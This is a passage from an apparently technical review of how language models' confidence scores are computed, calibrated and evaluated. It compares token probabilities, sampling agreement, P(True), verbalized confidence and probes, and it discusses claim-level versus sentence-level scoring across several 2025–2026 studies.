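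*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use their confidence to decide when to answer. The researchers gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option of not answering. In all four, confidence from the first round predicted when the model would decline to answer in the second. The model's word probabilities and its separately stated confidence each contributed to the prediction. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, shifting the internal activity towards the pattern for high confidence made the model decline less often, and shifting it the other way made the model decline more often.

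This is better evidence for credences than a model's reports, because an internal state appears to be affecting the model's behaviour. But the researchers found the high-confidence pattern by comparing questions on which the model strongly favoured an answer over declining with questions on which the preference was weaker. The pattern may therefore partly represent a tendency not to decline, which would make its effect on declining unsurprising. The questions also had four fixed answers, so the results don't show that a score written after a sentence reflects the same internal state.

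In the debate about whether AI systems have minds, *Deflating Deflationism* (Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues, 2025) calls people who accept some mental descriptions of models "inflationists" and those who are more sceptical "deflationists". Sentence scores can be useful whichever side is right. LoVeC's training rewards agreement between the score and an outside fact-checker and never compares the score with an internal state, so reading its scores as forecasts requires fewer assumptions than reading them as reports of such a state.

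Whether scores are read as forecasts or as reports of the model's credence affects what counts as an improvement. Suppose sentences that a model scores at 0.9 turn out to be true 70% of the time, and a developer changes those scores to 0.7. The new scores are better forecasts, but they may be worse reports of the model's credence, which might still be 0.9. Even when scores are read as forecasts, a good record on biographies is little evidence that they will be reliable in medicine, where they may never have been checked.

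### Whether stated probabilities fit together

Forecasts can be checked against each other even before anyone knows the outcomes. Probabilities are coherent if they follow the basic rules of probability. For example, the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, and "A and B" can never be more probable than A. Someone who accepts bets at incoherent probabilities is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether such rules apply to language models as norms of rationality at all. Either way, coherence matters to a person using the scores because at least one number in an incoherent set must be wrong.

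Some early arguments that models' probabilities are incoherent were about the probability that a model writes a sentence. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) argues that a model's probabilities for a statement and its negation can add up to less than 1. One reason is that the model also gives probability to other text. In the paper's example of a language with only four sentences, "p" has a probability of a quarter and "not p" has zero. A model could still give coherent numbers if someone asked how likely each statement was to be true.

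In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) showed 15 models a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall within various ranges. Four basic ranges and their combinations made 14 events, and the models answered each question in a separate session. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to either. The last number should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two. Someone could guarantee a profit of about 1.1% of the total stake by placing equal bets on the small fall, on the small rise and against either happening.

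This guaranteed profit is also the smallest $d$ for which changing each probability by at most $d$ could make the whole set coherent. It averaged 0.002 (about 0.2 percentage points) for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 0.199 (about 20 percentage points) for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent.

The models' accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, although the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Questions that combined two stocks or several days made the probabilities less coherent, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the incoherence tenfold. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that was certain every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent. Andrews and Sarkar note that they measured the coherence of answers, which may not reflect what a model believes.

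Results also depend on how strict the test is. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to estimate probabilities from models' internal activity and checked them against four rules. In every combination of model and subject, at most 0.206% of the pairs of statements followed all four. But the test counted any deviation larger than one part in 100 million as a failure. The size of the deviations, which Andrews and Sarkar measured, matters more to someone deciding whether to use the estimates.

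Another test in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) checks whether a model gives the same probability to the same event when the description changes. A similar test for sentence scores might compare the scores of "She was born in Bergen in 1871" and "Her birth took place in Bergen in 1871". If the scores differed much, at least one would be a poor guide to whether the statement was true.

Tests that combine or negate sentences give sensible results only if each score is the probability that everything in the sentence is true. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to "She was born in Bergen in 1871" and 0.4 to "She was born in 1871". These scores are incoherent as probabilities, because the first sentence can be true only if the second is. A trader could sell a bet on the first at 0.6, buy a bet on the second at 0.4, and be sure of making at least 0.2. But both scores could be reasonable if each is the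 expected share of the sentence's claims that are true. For example, a probability of 0.8 for Bergen and 0.4 for 1871 would give the first sentence an average of 0.6.

Negation causes the same problem. Suppose a model assigns probability 1 to Solvik having been born in Bergen in 1874. With graded labels, "She was born in Bergen in 1871" should get about 0.5, because it is half right. "She was not born in Bergen in 1871" is true and should get 1. The two scores add up to 1.5 rather than 1, so a model that had learned the graded labels perfectly would fail a standard coherence test.

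## Whether sentences or smaller units can be scored more reliably

Two large studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether smaller units can be scored more reliably. In tests on ordinary prose, Bouchard and colleagues found that scores distinguish true from false claims better than true from false whole sentences. Amit and colleagues tested answers such as matrices and found that scores distinguish correct from incorrect whole rows better than correct from incorrect single entries. The studies also used different tasks, signals and labels, so unit size may not be the only reason for the disagreement.

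### Claims and sentences in prose

Bouchard and colleagues had five models write 500 biographies each and answer 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. They scored every answer both by claim and by sentence. The table shows the AUROC of the best sampling-based method for each unit.

| Model | Biographies: claims | Biographies: sentences | Science and geography: claims | Science and geography: sentences |
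|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.800 | 0.678 | 0.673 | 0.596 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.759 | 0.694 | 0.670 | 0.573 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.783 | 0.695 | 0.718 | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o | 0.727 | 0.652 | 0.704 | 0.633 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.794 | 0.716 | 0.672 | 0.626 |

Claims are scored more reliably than sentences in all ten comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.12, when each unit is scored with its best method. Claims remain ahead in all ten by about the same amount when both units are scored with one method, the average probability that a sampled answer entails the unit. The result therefore isn't explained by the best method sometimes differing between claims and sentences.

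Results for other signals are less consistent. When the models stated their confidence in words, claims did better by at most 0.07, while sentences tied once and did better once. With the method that turns units into questions, sentences did better in seven of ten comparisons. That test slightly favoured sentences, because each sentence got two questions and each claim only one.

Claims also had a small advantage in calibration. With the entailment method, ECE was 0.10 to 0.17 for claims and 0.13 to 0.22 for sentences, and claims did better in every pairing. But the method mattered more than the unit. Checking whether answers to questions about a sentence matched exactly gave calibration errors of 0.09 to 0.20 for sentences, while some graph-based methods had calibration errors above 0.7 for claims.

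Brier scores were also better for claims than for sentences, but part of that difference comes from the share of units that are true. If a share $p$ of units is true, giving every unit the score $p$ produces a Brier score of $p(1-p)$. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, this is 0.20 for claims and 0.25 for sentences. The entailment method scored 0.18 and 0.26, so it did slightly better than the constant score on claims and slightly worse on sentences.

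Bouchard and colleagues also averaged the scores in each answer to predict its accuracy. In biographies, the best claim-based averages had correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 with accuracy, compared with 0.49 to 0.57 for the best sentence-based averages. On science and geography, the ranges were 0.37 to 0.61 for claims and 0.29 to 0.41 for sentences. The comparison may be uneven. The researchers calculated an answer's accuracy by averaging its unit labels, which suggests they compared claim scores with the share of true claims and sentence scores with the share of true sentences. A share based on four or five sentences varies more by chance than one based on more than 20 claims, so it is harder to predict.

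### Entries and lines in generated tasks

Amit and colleagues call their benchmark SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target). Its main results cover more than 50 models and six kinds of task, with nearly 55,000 units in total. The tasks are to multiply matrices, compute their Kronecker product, predict a program's output, work out the truth values of logical variables, replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner, and list all the words of a certain kind in a passage.

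An atom in SALT is the smallest part of an answer that makes sense alone, such as one number in a matrix. A line is a larger group of atoms, such as a row. The benchmark compares each atom with the one in the same position in the known answer. If the correct row is "12 7 135" and the model writes "12 7 130", two of its three atoms are correct but the line is wrong.

Most of the confidence scores came from the probabilities of the words and numbers that the model wrote. AUROC was significantly higher for lines than for atoms (p ≈ $8\times10^{-9}$ in a test that compared the two units model by model). The gap was small for DNA and much larger for word lists. After adjustment with labelled data, however, calibration was slightly better for atoms, with a lower average ECE, although the difference was significant in only two of the six tasks.

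This AUROC pools units from many answers. Amit and colleagues also measured AUROC within each answer, and for many models the result for atoms was between 0.45 and 0.7. Some of these models were therefore little better than chance at identifying which number in a matrix was wrong.

A pooled AUROC gives very little direct evidence of how well a score ranks claims within the same biography. If 500 biographies each contain the same numbers of true and false claims, only one in 500 of the true-false pairs comes from a single biography. The other pairs compare claims about different people. When the share of true claims varies between biographies, a score can do well on these pairs just by separating easy subjects from hard ones.

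The correlations from Bouchard and colleagues suggest how much this matters. For Llama 4's biographies, claim entailment had an AUROC of 0.79, and its average score in each biography correlated at 0.70 with accuracy. Some of the AUROC could therefore have come from separating easy subjects from hard ones. On science and geography, the AUROC was still 0.67, but the correlation was only 0.09. Separating easy questions from hard ones can't explain much of that result, so the scores probably did distinguish true from false claims within answers. Calculating AUROC within each answer would test this directly.

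SALT's advantage for lines is also a pooled result, and some of it may come from differences in difficulty between problems. Line length could also contribute. The best ranking method adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities, so each extra token lowers the total. Long lines tend to get lower scores, and they also have more chances to contain a mistake.

### Errors that come together

Errors in SALT tend to cluster. Once 15% of the earlier atoms in an answer were wrong, only about half of the later ones were correct. Hard problems could produce this pattern by themselves, since they cause mistakes throughout an answer. The marking rule could also exaggerate it. If the correct list is "cat dog horse" and the model leaves out "cat", then "dog" and "horse" both count as errors because they are in the wrong position.

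To test whether early errors cause later ones, Amit and colleagues replaced letters in partly finished DNA answers, without adding or removing any, and had the models write the next letter again. Correcting earlier mistakes raised the chance of a correct next letter by 12 percentage points on average, and adding mistakes lowered it by 23. After each was adjusted for the other, the accuracy of the whole preceding answer had about twice the effect of the accuracy of its last ten letters. Longer answers were also linked to lower accuracy, even when everything written so far was correct.

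Clustering could explain why lines are easier to rank than atoms. A simple model shows how. Suppose a unit has $k$ parts, $f$ of them false, and its score is the average of the scores of its parts. Suppose also that these scores are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread for true and false parts but a lower mean for false ones. If scores for individual parts have an AUROC of $A$, the AUROC for separating this unit from an entirely true one is

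$$A_{\text{unit}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{f}{\sqrt{k}}\;\Phi^{-1}(A)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Averaging reduces the difference between true and false to $f/k$ of its original size, but it also reduces the random variation to $1/\sqrt{k}$. The larger unit is easier to rank when $f$ is greater than $\sqrt{k}$.

For a unit with four parts, the results are as follows.

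| False parts | Unit AUROC if parts have 0.60 | Unit AUROC if parts have 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

A matrix row with nearly every number wrong belongs near the bottom of the table, while a sentence about Solvik with one wrong year belongs in the first row. The same scoring method could therefore do better on lines in SALT and on claims in biographies. The model is rough, because the scores of neighbouring parts aren't independent, but it shows that the two findings can both be right.

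### Why whole passages can look well calibrated

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* reports smaller calibration errors for whole passages than for smaller units. Averaging can reduce calibration error without making the scores more informative, so this result does not necessarily support scoring larger units.

The study averages both scores and labels over a passage's claims. Let $e_i=c_i-y_i$ be the difference between the score and the label of claim $i$, and let $\bar e$ be the average difference in a passage with $n$ claims. Then

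$$\bar e^{\,2}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i^2-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_i-\bar e)^2 .$$

The left side is the squared error for the passage, and the first term on the right is the average squared error for its claims. The subtracted term is never negative, so the passage's error can't exceed the average for its claims. If each of 20 independent claims has a 70% chance of being true and a score of 0.7, the expected Brier score is 0.21 for the claims and about 0.01 for the passage. The scores don't distinguish between the claims in either case.

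ECE can fall in a similar way. Suppose that in every passage, half the claims score 0.9 and half score 0.5, and 70% of the claims in each half are true. Each half is off by 0.2, so the claim ECE is 0.2. But the average score in each passage is 0.7, which matches its accuracy, so the passage ECE is zero.

Averaging claim scores over a passage doesn't cancel errors that all go in the same direction. In biographies by Llama3-8B, the method that ignores samples not mentioning a claim was too confident about most claims, so averaging barely reduced its ECE, from 0.374 for claims to 0.358 for passages. Sampling support had a smaller bias, and its ECE fell from 0.100 to 0.056. Its Brier score fell from 0.178 to 0.033, partly for the mathematical reason above.

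A fairer test compares different ways of predicting the same passage's accuracy. For Llama3-8B's biographies, averaged claim ratings correlated more strongly with accuracy than ratings of the whole text did, and they had a lower ECE (0.257 compared with 0.387). The raw comparison between claims and passages suggests the opposite.

### The least confident words

Averaging can also hide a short error among many confident words. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, propose scoring the whole answer by the pair of neighbouring words in which the model was least confident. They calculate each word's confidence as the average probability of its tokens, and each pair's confidence as the average of its two words.

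Suppose the word probabilities for "She was born in Bergen in 1871" are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.60, 0.95 and 0.30. Their average is 0.83, which makes the sentence look fairly safe. The adjacent pair of words with the lowest average is "in 1871", at about 0.63. In a longer answer the overall average could be higher, but the average for "in 1871" would still be low.

On four sets of fairly short question-answering tasks, the method had an average AUROC of 0.80 for separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Perplexity, which is based on the average log probability over the whole answer, reached 0.62. An answer counted as correct if its meaning was close enough to that of a reference answer.

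The advantage was smaller on RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and descriptions based on supplied documents. Scoring each text by its lowest-scoring word pair gave an AUROC of 0.59 overall, compared with 0.47 for perplexity. The AUROC reached 0.62 on questions but was no better than chance on summaries and on descriptions of structured data. Longer texts contain more word pairs, so an unusual but correct phrase is more likely to have the lowest score. Wider windows, which average over more words, gave better results on RAGTruth, while two-word windows worked better than three-word windows on the short questions.

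The method can also flag an answer correctly without finding the mistake in it. Among 411 RAGTruth answers with errors, the lowest-scoring pair overlapped a human-marked error in only 14%. The method picked out "opposed Indian" in the false statement that France opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War, but it missed unsupported instructions for baking eggs because the model had written them with high confidence.

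The choice between the lowest score and the average depends partly on what is being predicted. The lowest score suits a test of whether an answer contains any error, which is how Qiao and colleagues used it on RAGTruth. Bouchard and colleagues predicted how much of an answer was accurate, and correlations fell by 0.10 to 0.17 when they used the lowest unit score instead of the average.

### Testing the explanations

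The clustering model can give a rough estimate of how much having several claims per sentence lowers AUROC. Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies have a claim AUROC of 0.80 and behave as if each sentence had about 2.4 independent claims. On that estimate, a false sentence has about 1.2 false claims, and the formula gives a sentence AUROC of about 0.75. The measured value was 0.68, so combining claims could account for a bit under half of the gap between claim and sentence AUROC.

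The entailment method may add to the problem. Another sampled biography might confirm where Solvik was born without mentioning the year. It would support the claim about the place but not the full sentence, even if the sentence were true. The more details a true sentence contains, the less likely another answer is to include them all.

**Label noise.** Wrong labels make scores look worse than they are. If true and false units are equally common and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is wrong at random, an AUROC of $A$ becomes

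$$A_{\text{measured}}=0.5+(1-2\varepsilon)(A-0.5),$$

which is equivalent to a result that Amit and colleagues derive. With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect score would appear to have an AUROC of 0.90.

In the regraded sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's output, the two graders disagreed on 18.5% of sentences and 8.2% of claims. If they made independent mistakes at the same rate, about 10% of the sentence labels and 4% of the claim labels would be wrong. Correcting for these errors would raise the sentence AUROC in biographies from 0.68 to about 0.72 and the claim AUROC from 0.80 to about 0.83, shrinking the gap only from 0.12 to 0.10. The graders may also share some mistakes, which would make the real error rates higher. Grader error can't explain SALT's results, because SALT's labels follow exactly from the marking rule.

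A difference in the share of true units doesn't by itself change AUROC, but it does affect other measures such as F1, which combines the share of accepted units that are true with the share of true units that are accepted. For Llama 4's science and geography answers, accepting everything would give an F1 of 0.85 for claims and 0.70 for sentences. The entailment method, with a threshold chosen to maximize F1, scored 0.84 and 0.70. The apparent advantage for claims came entirely from claims being true more often.

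Task and signal are the hardest explanations to separate, because Bouchard and colleagues mostly used agreement between samples on prose, while Amit and colleagues mostly used word probabilities on structured answers. The first study does show that the signal can matter, since the advantage of claims reversed when the signal came from answers to generated questions. The second shows that the task can matter, since the advantage of lines varied a lot between SALT's tasks.

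A better comparison would present the same facts in two versions of each biography, one with several facts per sentence and one with a single fact per sentence. Researchers would label every claim once and count a sentence as true only if all its claims were true. They would score both versions with sampling and with word probabilities, and calculate AUROC within each biography. If single-fact sentences did as well as extracted claims, the number of claims per sentence would be the likely cause of the gap. If the gap remained, extraction or missing context would be a better explanation.

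Researchers could use the same data to test whether claim scores or sentence scores are more useful for finding false sentences. They could combine the claim scores into a prediction for each sentence and compare it with a direct sentence score, using the same labels for both. They could then repeat the test on SALT, with the same number of errors either spread across lines or concentrated in a few, to see whether clustering is enough to reverse the result.

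## Which signal the score should be computed from

A sentence's confidence score can be computed from the probabilities of its words, its agreement with other answers to the same question, the model's own assessment of whether the sentence is true, or activity inside the network. Different signals have performed best in different tests, partly because each test used text that suits some signals better than others.

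### Token probabilities

If a model gave the tokens of a sentence probabilities of $p_1,\dots,p_k$, the usual ways to get a single number are

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_j,\qquad \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j,\qquad \min_j p_j .$$

In the earlier example, the words of "She was born in Bergen in 1871" had probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.60, 0.95 and 0.30. If each word is one token, the scores differ widely.

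| Calculation | Score |
|---|---|
| Product of all seven (sum of logarithms −1.84) | 0.16 |
| Mean | 0.83 |
| Geometric mean (the inverse of perplexity) | 0.77 |
| Lowest | 0.30 |
| Highest | 0.99 |

As noted earlier, the product penalizes long sentences, while the mean can hide one doubtful word.

Amit and colleagues compared eight formulas for combining token probabilities into a score on SALT, their benchmark of matrices, DNA sequences and other answers that a program can check. The sum of log probabilities ranked units best. The highest token probability was the best calibrated by a tiny margin, even though it ignores the tokens the model was less sure of. But they had first adjusted the scores with labelled data, and after such an adjustment even a nearly constant score can have a low calibration error. Without adjustment, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the mean probability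 rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to above 0.5 near the end.

None of these formulas separates doubt about a fact from doubt about how to phrase it. Roughly speaking,

$$\Pr(\text{sentence})=\Pr(\text{fact})\times\Pr(\text{wording}\mid\text{fact}).$$

Suppose a model that is about to give Maren Solvik's year of birth has a 0.5 chance of choosing 1874, which is correct, and a 0.4 chance of choosing 1871.

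| Sentence | Chance of this year | Chance of this wording | Probability of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in 1874. | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Her birth took place in 1874. | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| She was born in 1871. | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

The first two sentences make the same claim, but one is 20 times as probable as the other. The false sentence is 16 times as probable as the true one with the unusual wording. Averaging over tokens would shrink these gaps, but the score would still depend on wording. The claim-conditioned probability of Fadeeva and colleagues, described earlier, is one attempt to remove that dependence.

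### Agreement, verdicts and stated numbers

Sampling methods handle differences in wording by comparing meanings. If another answer says "Her birth took place in 1874", it supports "She was born in 1874" just as much as an exact copy would. The version of self-consistency that Zhang and colleagues tested against LoVeC samples ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and scores each sentence by how much those answers agree with it. LUQ works similarly, using the entailment ratio explained earlier.

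P(True) asks the model whether the sentence is true. The score can be the probability of "True" alone, or its share of the two permitted answers:

$$\frac{p(\text{True})}{p(\text{True})+p(\text{False})}.$$

This choice can affect ranking as well as calibration. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on short true and false statements in eight languages. Dividing by the total raised the average AUROC from 0.59 to 0.69 and lowered ECE from 0.34 to 0.21. The probability of "True" alone also depends on how likely the model is to reply with something else, which may have little to do with the statement.

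Verbalized confidence is a number that the model writes itself. The method doesn't require access to the model's token probabilities, so it works with any chatbot, but the result depends heavily on how the prompt is worded.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Before training anything, Zhang and colleagues measured how well these signals rank sentences. The table shows each signal's Spearman correlation with the truth labels for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-It.

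| Signal | Llama, WildHallu | Llama, biographies | Gemma, WildHallu | Gemma, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.134 | 0.108 | 0.351 | 0.395 |
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.173 | 0.254 | 0.310 |
| Self-consistency | 0.478 | 0.588 | 0.432 | 0.530 |
| LUQ | 0.568 | 0.638 | 0.500 | 0.692 |

Both sampling methods did better than both kinds of direct question in every column. Whether P(True) or verbalized confidence did better depends on the model.

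The low figures for Llama may understate how much information the model had about which sentences were wrong. When Zhang and colleagues trained a version of P(True), its correlation on WildHallu rose to 0.475, about level with self-consistency. Results from *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* also suggest that the test mattered. That study used the same Llama model and questions but scored single claims. P(True) with context ranked those claims slightly better than sampling support did, the reverse of the order here. The reversal could come from scoring claims instead of sentences, since a half-right sentence is hard to judge "True" or "False", or from differences in the prompts or the calculation. Zhang and colleagues describe their score as the likelihood of the "true" label, which suggests that they didn't divide by the total.

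Amit and colleagues found that token probabilities significantly outperformed verbalized methods on SALT, in both calibration and ranking. They count P(True) as a verbalized method, along with stated numbers. Each comparison used more than 500 pairs of results that differed only in the scoring formula.

Goren and colleagues found the opposite when they chose a signal for selective abstraction, their method of replacing doubtful claims with vaguer ones. Verbalized confidence gave a better trade-off between errors and retained information than P(True) or token probabilities.

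Wording probably explains much of this conflict. The main weakness of token probabilities is that they also depend on how a claim is phrased. SALT avoids this because its answers are matrix entries. If an entry is 135, the model has no paraphrases to choose from, so nearly all its uncertainty is about the number. The weakness matters more in selective abstraction, where the score has to rise as a claim becomes vaguer. "She was born in the 19th century" is more likely to be true than "She was born in 1871", but a model writing a biography may be much less likely to produce the vaguer sentence.

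The studies also used different prompts to get confidence scores. Goren and colleagues prompted models trained to reason, including GPT-5.2, to write one to three sentences of explanation before each score from 0 to 100. For their baseline, Zhang and colleagues prompted two much smaller models for only a number from 0 to 10. On SALT, the model had to judge every unit of an answer in a single prompt. The DNA answers contain nearly 100 units each, and it is hard to give that many useful probabilities in a row.

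No study settles which signal is best, because none tests them all on the same prose. Amit and colleagues left out sampling, and Zhang and colleagues left out plain token probabilities. The ranking of the token formulas also changes with the task. Their ranking on SALT's lines agreed fairly well with their ranking on AIME, a mathematics competition (Spearman 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE), but only weakly with their ranking on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

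The evidence on recent models is also thin. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B date from 2024. SALT covers more than 50 models, and the most advanced closed ones are GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The newest closed model in the selective abstraction tests is GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Bouchard and colleagues tested sampling on prose from larger models, using Gemini 2.5, GPT-4o and Llama 4. None of these comparisons includes a closed frontier model released in 2026, so a developer who uses one would have to repeat the test.

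### What reasoning does to the signal

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. To measure its effect, Amit and colleagues compared models of the same size and design with and without training to reason, and also prompted ordinary models to work step by step. Their main results are a 78% improvement in precision (the share of generated units that are correct), a 61% improvement in ECE and a 23% drop in AUROC.

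These are relative changes, so a 23% drop would lower an AUROC of 0.75 to about 0.58. The appendix to the same paper reports smaller effects on AUROC, with median drops of about 2% for step-by-step prompts, 5% for reasoning models and 12% for reasoning models given such a prompt. It also reports that ECE improved by 16% to 21% for reasoning models. The direction of the effects is therefore clearer than their size.

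Part of the drop may come from the researchers' decision to score only the final answer and ignore the reasoning before it. If a model has already worked out "130" in its reasoning, it only has to copy the number into the answer, and the probability of that token will be close to 1 whether the calculation was right or wrong. Any doubt would have shown up earlier, in the reasoning. Sampling might avoid this problem, because the model reasons from the beginning for each sample and can reach a different number, but SALT didn't test this.

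Reasoning models seem to have lower ECE because their precision is higher. Amit and colleagues divided the difference in ECE between reasoning and other models into the part explained by precision and the remainder. The first part lowered ECE by 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.15). The remainder raised it by 0.005 (95% confidence interval −0.026 to 0.049), so they detected no benefit from reasoning beyond its effect on precision.

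As another check, they fitted a line that predicts ECE from precision in 35 models without reasoning training. Nine reasoning models had an ECE 0.039 higher than the line predicted, a slightly worse result that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). Both analyses assume a straight-line relationship, but they also found that ECE fell with precision among models below 0.6 and rose with it among models above 0.6. Predictions from a straight line can therefore be wrong for the most accurate models, and reasoning models tend to be among them.

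Reasoning leaves fewer wrong entries in an answer, but it also makes the token probabilities less useful for finding the ones that remain.

### Comparing two probabilities of the same claim

Srey and colleagues try to cancel the effect of wording. They measure how probable a claim $y$ is when it follows a description of factual statements, $q_1(y)$, and when it follows a description of non-factual ones, $q_0(y)$. An odd phrase should be improbable in both settings, so the difference should mostly reflect whether the model associates the claim with truth. By Bayes' rule,

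$$E(y)=\log q_1(y)-\log q_0(y),\qquad c(y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(E(y)+\alpha)}} ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the logarithm of the odds that a claim is true before anyone has read it. If half the claims are true, $\alpha$ is zero.

The two paraphrases about Solvik show how this could work. In practice the method averages the logarithms over the tokens.

| Sentence | $\log q_1$ per token | $\log q_0$ per token | Difference | Score |
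|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in 1874. | −1.2 | −1.5 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Her birth took place in 1874. | −2.6 | −2.9 | 0.3 | 0.57 |

The wording lowers both figures for the second sentence by 1.4, so the scores are the same.

The cancellation won't usually be this exact. Srey and colleagues treat each log probability as an ideal value plus an error. If the two errors have the same mean, the same standard deviation $s$ and a correlation of $\rho$, and $\alpha$ is right, then

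$$\text{calibration error}\le\frac{s}{2\sqrt2}\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

With $s=1$, the limit is 0.35 for unrelated errors and 0.11 for errors with a correlation of 0.9. The limit applies to full probabilities, while the tested scores are per-token averages, so the limit explains why the method might work but doesn't guarantee that it does.

The researchers tested this score on 48,680 short statements, half of them true, with 12 models of up to 14 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Its average ECE was 0.115, compared with 0.206 for the normalized form of P(True), while its AUROC was about the same (0.689 and 0.694, respectively). Comparing the two probabilities clearly improved the AUROC, which was 0.60 to 0.63 for either probability alone.

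The low ECE is weak evidence that the scores are useful, because giving every one of these statements a score of 0.5 would produce an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.25. The new method's Brier score was 0.2405. In Hindi, where its ECE was lowest at 0.06, its AUROC was only 0.58 and its Brier score was 0.248, so most of its scores must have been close to 0.5. The English results are more encouraging, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.74 for normalized P(True).

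The method also requires a rough estimate of the share of claims that are true. When Srey and colleagues varied the share of false statements from 10% to 90% but left $\alpha$ at zero, ECE rose to about 0.4 at the extremes. Supplying the correct $\alpha$ brought it as low as 0.04. A developer could estimate the share of true claims for a whole system, but it may differ greatly between biographies of famous and obscure people. Nobody has yet tested the method on sentences within a long answer, where $q_1$ and $q_0$ would also depend on the preceding text.

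### Classifiers on internal activity

Probabilities and written answers are the end of a long calculation. A probe, the kind of small classifier mentioned earlier, uses the numbers inside the network instead. In its simplest form it takes the list of activations $h$ at one token and calculates

$$\Pr(\text{error}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

with weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that it learns from labelled text. Srey and colleagues cite earlier findings that truth corresponds approximately to a direction in these activations, which is the kind of pattern that such a formula can pick up.

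Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained classifiers to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model generates text. They used web search to label these details in long answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, their classifier had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. Labelling was expensive, but labels for one model's answers could also be used to train classifiers for other models.

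These classifiers score words, so a sentence score requires combining their outputs, which raises the same problem as combining claim probabilities. An error that isn't tied to a name, date or citation, such as a wrong explanation of why Solvik studied mosses, may have no obvious word to flag.

A trained probe adds very little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. But using one requires access to those activations, which for closed models normally only the developer has. Amit and colleagues didn't test probes, though they suggest that SALT's exact labels could help train better classifiers for small units.

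### Combining two signals

If two signals make different mistakes, their average may rank sentences better than either one does. Zhang and colleagues tried averaging LUQ and the DPO version of LoVeC. PopQA, in the table, is a set of questions about people, cities, films and companies.

| Model and questions | Spearman: LUQ | Spearman: LoVeC | Spearman: average of both | ECE-M: LoVeC | ECE-M: average of both |
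|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, WildHallu | 0.568 | 0.621 | 0.643 | 0.054 | 0.072 |
| Llama, biographies | 0.638 | 0.674 | 0.725 | 0.061 | 0.180 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.625 | 0.626 | 0.703 | 0.040 | 0.107 |
| Gemma, WildHallu | 0.500 | 0.518 | 0.561 | 0.013 | 0.051 |
| Gemma, biographies | 0.692 | 0.752 | 0.787 | 0.073 | 0.069 |
| Gemma, PopQA | 0.626 | 0.653 | 0.712 | 0.132 | 0.033 |

The average ranked sentences better in all six cases, with a correlation about 0.05 higher than LoVeC's alone, but calibration got worse in four, most of all for Llama's biographies.

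At least one of the reported figures looks wrong. For Llama on WildHallu, the Brier scores are 0.145 for LUQ, 0.063 for LoVeC and 0.119 for the average of the two methods' confidence scores. The Brier score of an average can't exceed the average of the two Brier scores, which here is 0.104, so the three figures can't all come from the same sentences and labels. According to the paper, this test also used iterative tagging, in which every method scores a fixed text, but LoVeC's figures for Llama match its results in free-form tagging, where the model writes its own text. The improvement appears with both models and all three sets of questions, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

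Averaging also gives up LoVeC's speed, and a program with a fixed cutoff would have to recalibrate the average before relying on it.

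## Whether calibrated scores come from training or from later adjustment

Training can teach a model to write calibrated scores. Post-hoc calibration uses labelled examples to correct the scores without changing the model. It works on any score, including one from a closed model, whereas training needs access to the model's weights. But training can also improve how well the scores rank true sentences above false ones, which post-hoc calibration can do little to change.

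### Rewards that favour the true probability

Suppose a sentence has probability $p$ of being true and the model gives it a score of $c$. Under the log rule, the reward is $\log c$ if the sentence is true and $\log(1-c)$ if it is false. Under the squared-error rule, the reward is $-(c-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one. Both rules give the highest average reward when the score equals the average label, as derived earlier for graded labels. With true-or-false labels that average is $p$, so the model maximizes its average reward by writing $c=p$.

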